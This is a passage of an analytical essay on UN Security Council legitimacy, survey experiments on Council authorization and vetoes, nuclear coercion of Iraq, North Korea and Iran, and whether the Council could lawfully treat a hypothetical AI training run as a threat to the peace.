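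Democracies, rich countries and states then serving on the Council were less critical than others, while targets of Chapter VII measures were more critical. Non-democracies complained about procedure even more than democracies did. Binder and Heupel doubt that this reflects a commitment to democratic principles and suspect that these states wanted more influence. The favourable share rose from 22 per cent in 1991 to 36 per cent in 2003, then fell to 19 per cent in 2006. The 2003 peak is surprising because the debate took place seven months after the invasion of Iraq, when many commentators thought the Council had been humiliated. Perhaps some governments thought more highly of the Council because it had refused to approve the war, but seven debates are too few to tell.

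Binder and Heupel classify an institution's legitimacy as low if less than a third of the statements about it are favourable. They adapted this threshold from research on media coverage and on public support for a European court, and it is probably too harsh here. On average only 43 states took part in a debate, and satisfied governments have little reason to speak, so the statements probably overrepresent critics. Binder and Heupel acknowledge this bias and that diplomats posture. The differences between subjects and between groups of states are more reliable than the overall figure, since the bias affects every subject and group to some extent.

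Binder and Heupel think their results are a problem for both Claude and Hurd's explanation and Voeten's. They ask why states would seek approval from a body they hold in such low regard, which is a fair question for Claude and Hurd. Against Voeten, they point out that states object to great-power dominance and that no speaker praised the Council for restraining the great powers. This is less convincing, because a government can find an agreed limit useful without liking the states that set it, and it would not use a debate on an annual report to express its appreciation. Voeten's explanation fits the speeches better. But Libya and Kadi suggest that fairness matters more for sanctions than for wars, because sanctions need the cooperation of nearly every government for years, while a few willing states can fight a war.

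### American opinion

Voters have been easier to study than governments. In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, Chapman and Reiter (2004) looked at presidents' approval ratings during every militarized dispute between the United States and another country from 1945 to 2001. Americans tend to rally behind their president when such a dispute begins. The rally was up to nine percentage points larger when the Security Council supported the American use of force.

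Chapman and Reiter controlled for other influences, but the Council is more likely to back wars against obvious aggressors, and Americans would probably have supported those wars anyway. Polls on individual interventions show how much other factors matter. *Social Cues* (Chu 2025) collects several from the 1990s onwards. In 1994, 34 per cent of Americans supported intervention in Haiti, which the Council had approved, while in 1999, 53 per cent supported the bombing over Kosovo without Council approval.

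Experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. In 2011 Joseph Grieco and colleagues published a telephone experiment in which the joint endorsement of the Council and NATO raised Americans' support for military action by 24 to 27 points. They found that UN authorization helped to win a majority among Republicans and was essential for one among Democrats. But they varied the two endorsements together, so their result cannot show how much of the increase came from the Council. A later experiment, held just after the 2016 election and reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, suggested that President Trump could gain support among Republicans by working through the UN.

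Chu separated the effect of Council approval from that of NATO approval. In his first survey, 1,000 Americans read an invented news article about armed groups killing thousands of civilians in a foreign country. In every version, the American government favoured intervention. One group read that NATO and the Council both opposed it, another that only NATO approved, and a third that both approved. NATO's approval alone raised support by 26.4 points, and the Council's approval added only another 4.3.

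Chu calls the Council's extra effect statistically insignificant, but by his figures it could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 11 points. A second survey added a version in which only the Council approved. The average effect there was 15.7 points for NATO and 6 for the Council, but with just 408 respondents, the margin of error on each is nearly ten points. NATO's approval probably matters a good deal to Americans and the Council's probably matters less, though how much less is uncertain. Both effects were measured against open opposition, so they may overstate what a government gains when an organization approves rather than staying silent.

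NATO's approval influences even Americans who understand the law. In the first survey, 237 people knew that, of the bodies listed, only the Council could authorize force, and NATO's approval influenced them about as much as it did everyone else. In another survey, Chu told some respondents that the intervention needed the Council's authorization to be legal, and NATO's approval still raised their support.

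### Opinion outside the United States

Chu's explanation is that people look to groups they identify with, whose approval signals that a policy is socially acceptable and puts some pressure on them to agree. NATO represents a community of democracies that Americans feel they belong to, while the Council includes friendly, rival and unfamiliar countries and represents no group in particular.

If this is right, the most persuasive institution should vary by country, and Chu's surveys abroad suggest that it does. He asked 7,852 people in Japan, a democracy that does not belong to NATO, about an American intervention. NATO's approval alone raised their support by about 16 points, and the Council's alone by about 7. Among 1,839 Egyptians, neither NATO's approval nor the Council's had a statistically significant effect, even though Egyptians might be expected to value a worldwide body above a Western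 alliance. Approval by the Arab League raised their support by almost 6 points.

Politicians may react differently from voters, but the evidence on them is thin. Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020), in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, ran an experiment on American foreign policy professionals and found that multilateral approval influenced them more than it did the public. In 2023 Chu had a polling company ask 103 British members of parliament whether they would rather have NATO's or the Council's approval for a humanitarian intervention, if they could have only one. Forty-seven per cent chose NATO's, 21 per cent chose the Council's, and nearly a third were undecided. This was a poll, not an experiment, and Britain belongs to both bodies. Members of the Indian or Brazilian parliament might well have preferred the Council's approval.

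### Who casts the veto

In 2024 permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report. Governments therefore have good reason to ask how a veto affects public support, a question Japanese researchers have studied most closely.

*Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization* (Matsumura and Tago, 2019) reports an experiment conducted in Japan in 2014. About 2,000 people read about an imaginary Middle Eastern government that was massacring protesters, and about a United States request for the Council to authorize force. They then read one of six outcomes of that request, and in every version the United States attacked. Matsumura and Tago repeated part of the experiment in 2018 with about 1,250 people.

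| Outcome in the Council | Support for the attack, 2014 | Support for sending Japanese forces, 2014 | Support for the attack, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members approve | 52% | 38% | 63% |
| Russian veto | 51% | 35% | not tested |
| Chinese veto | 48% | 30% | not tested |
| British veto | 41% | 25% | not tested |
| French veto | 38% | 23% | 45% |
| United States withdraws its draft | 36% | 23% | 35% |

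The four vetoes have the same legal effect, since each leaves the attack without authorization, but respondents reacted to them very differently. A Russian veto hardly affected support for the attack, while a French one reduced it by 14 points in 2014 and by 18 in 2018. Matsumura and Tago had predicted this difference from Chapman's theory that surprising vetoes matter most.

Their other results fit the theory less well. If unexpected support is informative, support from Russia and China should be reassuring, but telling respondents how rarely those two approve such a resolution made no measurable difference, perhaps because they already knew. The Council's decision also had little effect on how costly, long or bloody people expected the war to be. It did change their views on whether the attack was legal and legitimate, and on whether the United States was acting for the world's benefit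 or its own. These views are closer to the beliefs that interest Hurd than to a calculation of costs.

Chu's theory could explain the same figures, because Britain and France are democracies friendly to Japan as well as unlikely users of the veto. The experiment cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of friendship without a case in which a friend was expected to object or a rival was not. The samples also came from online panels, and Matsumura and Tago warn against applying the percentages to Japan as a whole. The differences between the outcomes are more reliable because respondents were randomly assigned the outcome they read about.

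Withdrawing the draft was the worst outcome for the United States, noticeably worse than losing to a Russian veto. Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda found a similar result, which they called an "A for effort", in an earlier Japanese experiment published in 2015. Support was about the same whether the Council approved unanimously, approved with several members against or abstaining, or failed to approve because of Russian and Chinese vetoes. Support was lower when the United States did not seek approval because it expected opposition.

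Effort may not be the whole explanation, because respondents may have been reacting to the lack of a Council majority. In the 2014 experiment, a majority of the Council backed the United States in all four veto cases, but not when it withdrew its draft. Either way, a government that expects a Russian or Chinese veto seems to lose little Japanese support by holding the vote anyway, and may lose a lot if, like NATO over Kosovo, it avoids the vote.

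### From opinion to permission

Perceived legitimacy can make an operation easier to carry out. Matsumura and Tago cite Turkey, which let the coalition use its territory against Iraq in 1991, when the Council had authorized the war, but refused the United States in 2003, when the Council had not. The two wars also differed in other ways, and Turkish voters strongly opposed the second. But if approval helps secure bases and allies, an operation may end sooner and kill fewer people. Even someone who thinks the Council has no special right to authorize war would then have a moral reason to seek its approval.

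Public acceptance does not by itself make an intervention permissible, however. The same intervention gained support among Americans when NATO approved it and among Egyptians when the Arab League did, but it cannot have been right in one country and wrong in the other. Japanese respondents largely ignored a Russian veto without knowing why Russia had cast it, and they would presumably have ignored a well-founded one too. Habitually discounting Russia's vetoes is reasonable if Russia usually casts them for selfish reasons, but judging a particular veto still requires looking at the reasons for it.

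General goodwill towards the UN is an even poorer guide. In a 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, reported by China Daily, two-thirds of Americans said the US should be more willing to make decisions within the UN, even if this meant accepting a policy that was not its first choice. People can easily say this when nobody has told them which policy they would have to accept.

These figures may also not apply to a dispute about technology. Chu, like Matsumura and Tago, told respondents as a fact that a massacre was happening. With the AI training run, the public would not know whether there was any danger. That might make people rely more on the Council, as many Canadians said they would over Iraq's weapons in 2003. It might also make approval matter less. Chu expects social pressure to weaken when people think their own country's security is at stake, and a government that wanted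 to bomb the data centre would tell its voters that it was.

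## Nuclear precedents: Council coercion of Iraq, North Korea and Iran

If the Council ever acted against an AI training run, most of the world would have to rely on other people's claims about the danger. Nuclear programmes raise the same difficulty, because governments can hide them and they have both civilian and military uses. All five permanent members have had nuclear weapons since Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, so they have been telling other states to give up something they keep themselves. The Council has used Chapter VII to make such demands of Iraq, North Korea and Iran. It has done far less about Israel, India and Pakistan, which all built nuclear weapons.

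### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to change the voting rule for atomic weapons while it was still the only country that had them. In June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the Council's members and Canada. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The plan called for punishing states that built a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants, and Baruch wanted no permanent member to be able to veto the punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He proposed no change to the veto on other subjects.

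The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would remain unchanged. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only report to the Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that Baruch wanted it to give up. The talks had broken down by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

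The veto was probably not the main reason the Baruch Plan failed. The plan required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its territory and to abandon its bomb project, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage and would always know how to build them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may not have been willing to stop it for any plan. Still, Baruch's clause removing the veto over punishment gave him a respectable reason to refuse. The United States could count on most of the Council's votes in 1946, so majority voting would have let the Americans and their friends impose punishment whenever they thought it was due.

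Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, had overseen an earlier version of the plan and thought the clause worse than useless. He reasoned that no voting rule could make states punish a great power, because that would mean war. But a treaty could provide warning. If a government seized the authority's plants, the others would know long before it had bombs and could decide what to do.

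This is a good argument about great powers, but it doesn't cover other states. Without a veto, no permanent member could have shielded a smaller state that broke the rules. A narrower clause could have lifted the veto only when the violator was not a permanent member. The five would have remained immune but lost the power to protect client states, which has mattered a good deal in later cases.

### Iraq

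The Council has never demanded more disarmament of a state than it did of Iraq. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, after the coalition had freed Kuwait, it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any material for nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a new UN commission would search the country and destroy what they found. The embargo on Iraqi exports, in force since August 1990, would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. All five permanent members voted in favour, and Iraq, which had just lost a war, accepted within days.

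The inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which the IAEA had missed in the 1980s because it visited only the sites Iraq declared. (Much of this work began after Israel bombed Osirak, so the programme's existence does not show that the Council was wrong to condemn that attack.) By 1998 the IAEA had dismantled the programme, and the UN commission had supervised the destruction of some 38,000 chemical munitions. This is the best evidence that Council coercion can disarm a state, though Iraq disarmed only after a crushing military defeat.

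Iraq got very little in return. President Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power, and in 1997 President Clinton said they would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Resolution 687 did not require a change of government, but the reverse veto let the United States insist on one anyway. Iraq therefore had less reason to cooperate. It had also secretly destroyed many of its remaining weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so the inspectors could not confirm that they were gone.

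The embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and two successive heads of the UN's relief programme resigned in protest. The death toll is disputed. A 1999 survey suggested that child deaths had doubled in most of the country, but later surveys found no such rise, and two researchers concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 figures. Even without those figures, the hardship was serious enough to weaken support for the sanctions.

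By December 1998 the five permanent members no longer agreed on Iraq. That month the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, without a new resolution, because it had obstructed the inspectors. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back in. A year later the Council created a new inspection body and offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated, but China, France and Russia abstained from the vote and Iraq rejected the offer.

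In November 2002 all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". To get the votes, the American ambassador told the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" for war. Inspectors returned that month. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The Council had been right about Iraq in 1991, but it went on punishing the country for more than a decade over weapons that had mostly ceased to exist, which suggests how hard it may be for a suspected state to prove that it has disarmed.

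### North Korea

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea abandon its nuclear weapons completely and verifiably, banned trade in major arms and luxury goods, and froze the assets of people involved in the programme. At China's insistence the resolution cited Article 41, which covers only measures short of force. The United States and Britain had used old resolutions to justify war against Iraq, and China and Russia wanted to avoid any wording that could be read as permission for another war.

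China's votes for sanctions on North Korea, its treaty ally since 1961, are some evidence against the view that permanent members always protect their friends. The Council passed every sanctions resolution on North Korea from 2006 to 2017 unanimously. By the end of 2017, it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and told other states to send North Korean workers home.

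North Korea tested five more devices in that time and now has perhaps fifty warheads. The sanctions failed to prevent this partly because they depended on China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade. China's government wanted to restrain the programme, but it would not enforce the embargo strictly enough to risk the regime's collapse.

The five permanent members stopped agreeing on North Korea in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed further sanctions after a series of missile tests. By 2023 Russia was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo it had voted for. A panel of eight experts, including one from each permanent member, had reported on violations since 2009. Its last report described several by Russia, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon 2026), a newsletter article hostile to both governments.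 In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining.

Russia complained that the sanctions had no end date and wanted the Council to review them every year. The reverse veto gave this complaint some force, but a yearly renewal would have let Russia end the sanctions with one more veto, and Russia had a stake in whether they continued.

The veto left the sanctions in place but removed the people who monitored compliance. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team. It can publish the same kind of evidence, but outsiders trust its findings less because all its members already wanted the sanctions enforced.

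### Sanctions on Iran and the deal of 2015

In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council over undeclared nuclear work. China and Russia voted in favour. That July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran continued, and in December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned trade with its enrichment and missile programmes. The Council adopted three more resolutions on Iran by the end of 2008, and in 2010 Resolution 1929 extended the arms embargo and created a panel of experts.

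Iran objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment for peaceful purposes, but Article 103 of the UN Charter let the Council ban Iran's enrichment anyway. Whether the ban was fair is a separate question. It is reasonable to ask more of a government that has hidden nuclear work, but Iran could point out that several other members of the treaty enrich uranium without interference.

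Two elected members, Brazil and Turkey, voted against Resolution 1929. They had just persuaded Iran to send some of its uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel, and thought new sanctions would waste that opportunity. The five permanent members replied that the offer left Iran free to keep enriching. The permanent members, which could veto any such embargo against themselves, wanted to act sooner than Brazil and Turkey, which had no such protection and preferred to try a milder approach first.

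In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. In return, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which lifted its earlier sanctions. The Western negotiators were concerned that if Iran cheated, they would need a new resolution to restore the sanctions, which Russia or China could veto.

They solved it by changing what the Council would vote on. Under the procedure known as *snapback*:

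1. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council would then vote within thirty days on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. Unless that draft passed, all the earlier sanctions would return automatically.

Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the draft resolution to keep them lifted, so a member that wanted to protect Iran could not do so with its own veto. Russia and China had agreed to this in advance, which is hard to imagine them doing in the middle of a crisis. Their agreement shows that the five permanent members will sometimes give up using the veto to protect a state when they want a deal enough, although here they did so by strengthening its use to restore sanctions.

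### Two attempts at snapback

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and began reimposing its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was observing the limits. From 2019 Iran broke one limit after another. In August 2020 the American government claimed that it could still trigger snapback because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members disagreed, its president took no action, and almost every government acted as if snapback had not been triggered.

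France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, used the procedure in August 2025. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons. On 19 September four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

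The draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted fell far short of a majority, so no veto decided the result. Nine members voted against it, and an ordinary resolution needs nine votes to pass, so a Council without vetoes might well have restored the sanctions too. But the result could have been much less defensible, because Britain or France alone could have brought the sanctions back even if the other fourteen members had wanted to keep them lifted.

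China and Russia do not accept that the sanctions on Iran were restored. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out both sides' positions. China and Russia argue that the three European governments had no standing to start the procedure, and that Resolution 2231 ended in full on 18 October 2025, the date set ten years earlier. Iran's ambassador told the Council that the resolution had "ceased to have any legal effect", according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). The Europeans answer that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed. Britain's delegate says in a United Nations transcript from June 2026 that six earlier resolutions are back in force.

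Russia's best argument comes from the International Court of Justice, which said in its 1971 Namibia opinion that a party that does not meet its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. Russia cited this passage against the United States in 2020, and it fitted well because the United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal. It applies less well to the Europeans. They had delivered much less trade than Iran expected, and in 2023 they kept some sanctions they were due to lift, but by then Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits. Resolution 2231 also required only that a participant give notice. The European reading seems stronger, but no court is likely to rule on it, and two governments that reject it have the power to act on their view.

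### The Council and the war of 2026

Israel and the United States first bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, shortly after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. On 28 February 2026 they began a much larger war without asking the Council for authorization, and the United States justified it as self-defence. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran struck back at targets across the region, including in Gulf states that had not joined the attack.

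The Council condemned only the second of these. On 11 March it adopted Resolution 2817, which called Iran's strikes on its neighbours a breach of international law and a serious threat to peace. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records 136 co-sponsoring states and thirteen votes in favour, with China and Russia abstaining. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting then received four votes in favour, with Latvia and the United States against and nine members abstaining.

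The resolution's judgment of Iran is easy to defend, since the Gulf states had not attacked it. The Council's silence about the American and Israeli attack that started the war is more troubling. The Council judged only the conduct of the state that was bombed, because the United States would almost certainly have vetoed a draft condemning the attack. The abstentions on the Russian draft suggest that many members were unwilling to back Russia or to vote openly against a ceasefire.

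Iran had meanwhile closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. Bahrain proposed authorizing states to use "all necessary means" to keep it open. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that Russia, China and France opposed authorizing force. Bahrain changed the wording to "all defensive means necessary", then removed the authorization. The final text only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting ships. Russia and China still vetoed it on 7 April, with eleven members in favour and two abstaining.

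This veto changed very little in law, because states could already escort their own ships through the strait. The bargaining before the vote mattered more. Several governments, including France, an American ally, had refused to approve a war whose limits they could not control.

The disagreement about snapback was also stalling the Council's ordinary work. In March China and Russia tried to stop a meeting on the Iran sanctions committee, but they lost the vote eleven to two, and the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. The Express Tribune (2026) describes how the United States used the meeting to justify the war. The committee, however, decides by consensus, so any member can block its decisions. In April, according to Security Council Report, China and Russia apparently rejected the experts proposed for its monitoring panel and opposed an American request to update the sanctions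 list.

In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council again, for the first time in twenty years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and this time China and Russia voted against. Inspectors had not seen the bombed sites since June 2025, and Iran's ambassador to the agency said that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) cites an IAEA figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency had been unable to check the stock since the first attack.

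Eight days after the IAEA vote, China and Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had existed only on paper because members had to agree on the experts by consensus and never did (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The American delegate said that the two governments wanted to hide their own dealings with Iran. Russia's ambassador replied that the draft had no legal basis (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Both could be true, because a government that is evading the sanctions has a strong reason to think they have expired, and if it sincerely thinks so, it has no reason to want a panel.

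The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. China's delegate blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations". The European Union's delegate answered that no state should keep the Council from functioning properly (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The debate produced a summary for the Council, but the panel still had no mandate.

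Sanctions on North Korea and Iran now share a design fault. The bans have no end date, so any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing their repeal, but the monitors' mandates expire, so any permanent member that dislikes the bans can end the monitoring by vetoing its renewal. Governments that comply in good faith are still bound by the embargo, but no impartial body checks whether others comply. Giving the monitors a mandate as long as the sanctions would prevent this, although the permanent members would have to agree to it before they disagreed about the sanctions.

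The war has continued without the Council. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end it, but that by December the talks had stalled and both sides were still carrying out strikes. The United States says it is blockading Iran's ports, a military measure that the Council can authorize under Article 42, but no resolution has done so.

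### Israel, India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. On 6 June the Council unanimously condemned the tests in Resolution 1172. It called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. The following year the two countries fought a small war in Kashmir. The United States and others imposed their own sanctions but soon lifted most of them. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports, including all five permanent members, agreed to let India buy reactors and fuel. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons, though hardly anyone doubts that it does. The Council's 1981 resolution on Osirak asked Israel to accept inspections, but it did not and faced no consequences.

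The Council's Chapter VII powers depend on whether there is a threat to the peace, not on whether a state has broken a treaty. India and Pakistan, hostile neighbours that had both tested nuclear bombs, were a clearer threat in 1998 than Iran was in 2006. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still offers some defence for coercing Iraq, North Korea and Iran but not Israel, India or Pakistan, because the first three joined the treaty and then broke its rules, while the other three never joined. Membership matters because states that join get help with civilian nuclear technology in return for promising not to build nuclear weapons. But treating members more harshly on these grounds also gives governments a reason not to sign such treaties.

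Protection by a permanent member explains Israel's treatment better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but it explains North Korea's less well, since China voted against its ally for eleven years. The Council's response seems to have depended on whether all five permanent members saw a programme as a nuisance to themselves at the time. In 2006 they did, and China and Russia could support sanctions on North Korea and Iran with little harm to their own interests. Twenty years later both governments were more hostile to the United States, and Russia needed North Korean shells.

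Iran's complaint is stronger than the usual one about unequal treatment, because the sanctions limit its missiles and arms purchases while Israel, which has nuclear weapons and has never accepted full inspections, has bombed it twice. The sanctions might be easier to justify if they came with some protection against attack. Their supporters can reply that there is a reason to treat the two states differently, since Iran has threatened Israel for decades and has supplied weapons to groups that fire on it. That record justifies restraining Iran, but it doesn't justify exempting Israel's arsenal from every demand the Council makes.

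### Votes and compliance

If Council approval made states obey, the largest majorities should have worked best. They did not.

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Main demand or offer | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 687 (Iraq, 1991) | 12, 1, 2 | Disarm under inspection | Disarmed, but obstructed inspectors |
| 1172 (India and Pakistan, 1998) | 15, 0, 0 | Stop developing nuclear weapons | Kept building them |
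| 1718 (North Korea, 2006) | 15, 0, 0 | Abandon nuclear weapons | Tested five more |
| 1737 (Iran, 2006) | 15, 0, 0 | Suspend enrichment | Expanded it |
| 1929 (Iran, 2010) | 12, 2, 1 | Suspend enrichment, under wider sanctions | Negotiated limits by 2015 |
| 2231 (Iran, 2015) | 15, 0, 0 | Keep the limits in return for relief | Largely kept them until 2019 |

Six resolutions are too few to prove anything, and each case had other causes. Iran came to terms after the United States and the European Union cut off much of its oil trade and banking in 2012, which hurt it more than the Council's own sanctions did. The Council helped by making those measures easier for other governments to accept. Still, none of the three targeted governments seems to have obeyed because it recognized a duty to. Iraq gave in after losing a war, and Iran accepted limits when the states negotiating with it dropped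 their demand for zero enrichment and offered something in exchange.

The approvals were better as judgments about facts. Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, North Korea's bomb and Iran's undeclared nuclear work were all real. Much of this accuracy came from IAEA inspectors, who gave fifteen governments with different interests evidence that did not depend on an accuser's word. The Council's judgments were least accurate where inspectors could not get in, as in Iraq after 1998.

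Coercion also works only if the target believes that it will stop once the target complies, and the Council cannot easily guarantee this. Iraq destroyed its weapons but remained under an embargo until the invasion. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO's bombing helped to overthrow its government. North Korean officials cited this as proof that disarming is a mistake. Iran was keeping to the limits in its nuclear deal when the United States abandoned the agreement, which the Council had endorsed without a dissenting vote. The Council could do nothing about this because the United States could veto any penalty.

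## Threats to the peace: whether the Council could lawfully act against an AI project

Unlike Iraq, North Korea and Iran, the country hosting the hypothetical AI training run has broken no treaty, and no treaty classes an AI model as a weapon. The Council could still act if it found a threat to the peace, so its authority would depend on how broadly "threat" can be interpreted.

### From armies to epidemics

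Article 39 allows the Council to make three findings, two of which require something close to war. The Council has found a breach of the peace when armies were already fighting, as in Korea in 1950, the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Kuwait in 1990. An act of aggression, as the General Assembly defined it in 1974, is the use of armed force by one state against another. Training an AI model is neither, so the Council would have to call it a threat to the peace. It has applied that label to less and less warlike situations.

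| Resolution | What the Council called a threat | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 232 (1966) | White-minority rule in Southern Rhodesia | Imposed trade sanctions |
| 748 (1992) | Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and answer requests about the Lockerbie bombing | Banned flights and arms sales |
| 794 (1992) | The human tragedy caused by Somalia's civil war | Authorized force |
| 940 (1994) | The situation in Haiti under its military rulers | Authorized force |
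| 1373 (2001) | Any act of international terrorism | Gave every state new duties |
| 1540 (2004) | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Gave every state new duties |
| 2177 (2014) | The extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa | Asked states to help |

Somalia's war was mostly internal, and Haiti had no war. In January 1992 the leaders of the Council's members had declared that instability "in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" could threaten peace. Their statement was not binding, but it described fairly well what the Council went on to do.

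The Ebola resolution is the furthest the Council has moved from armed conflict in identifying a threat to the peace, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or order any state to act. It also linked the epidemic to war by warning that it could undo the recovery of countries recently in conflict. On Covid-19, in 2020, the Council said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, which is the language of Chapter VI. The Council's members can evidently agree to call something a threat without being ready to coerce anyone over it.

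In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflicts, even though the draft contained no sanctions. Twelve members supported it, India voted against and China abstained. Russia complained that the draft turned a scientific and economic question into a political one. A government could make the same complaint about a resolution on AI.

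The one limit the Charter's text still imposes is that the threat must be to *international* peace. An AI that helped a terrorist group make a pathogen, or attacked power grids in several countries, would almost certainly qualify, while an AI accident that ruined one company would not. Those who fear losing control of AI altogether would need to explain how this leads to violence against or between states, but a short explanation would be enough if the AI can carry out cyberattacks.

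The Council could also find a threat to the peace because worried governments are talking about bombing the training run. Article 39 does not require the Council to decide who is at fault, so the finding would be lawful. But if the Council then acted only against the host state, any group of states could create grounds for action against another state by threatening to attack it, even though Article 2(4) forbids such threats.

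### Rules for every state

Most Chapter VII measures deal with a particular crisis. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, has no end date and orders every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Many of its rules came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified at the time, so governments that had not joined the treaty had to follow much of it anyway. A committee of all fifteen Council members collects reports on what each state has done. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which covered a Council meeting on the attacks' 25th anniversary, credits the resolution with creating the Council's counter-terrorism machinery.

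The Council did something similar in April 2004, after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to use criminal laws, border checks and export controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups.

Critics objected that the Council was legislating by making general and permanent rules for states that had done nothing wrong. International law normally binds a state to new rules only if it accepts them. Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that fifteen states were not representative enough to legislate for the world. India, which was not on the Council, feared that the Council was taking over the General Assembly's role.

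The Charter does not clearly settle whether the Council's measures must concern a single country. Article 41 does not require it, but its examples all resemble sanctions on a particular country. Defenders of the two resolutions also argue that terrorists and smugglers will go wherever the law is weakest, so a rule that leaves out thirty countries may achieve very little.

The defenders probably have the better legal case, mainly because of how states responded. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both passed unanimously, with Pakistan voting for 1540, and every UN member reported to the committee on Resolution 1373. The International Court of Justice gave weight to this kind of practice in its 1971 ruling on abstentions. But most governments already wanted to suppress the private groups these rules targeted, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they would accept rules for an industry many of them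 are trying to build up. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 also had to consult widely, and they dropped a passage on intercepting ships because China objected.

### Limits without a regular judge

The fullest judicial discussion of Article 39 came in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities. In 1995 he argued before the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that the Council, which had set up the tribunal, had no power to create a court. The trial judges held that they could not examine the question, but the appeal judges held that they could. They described a threat to the peace as largely a political concept, but said the Council's finding of one must stay within the UN's purposes and principles, because the Charter does not leave the Council "unbound by law". They ruled against Tadić because there had plainly been a war and because the measures listed in Article 41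 are only examples.

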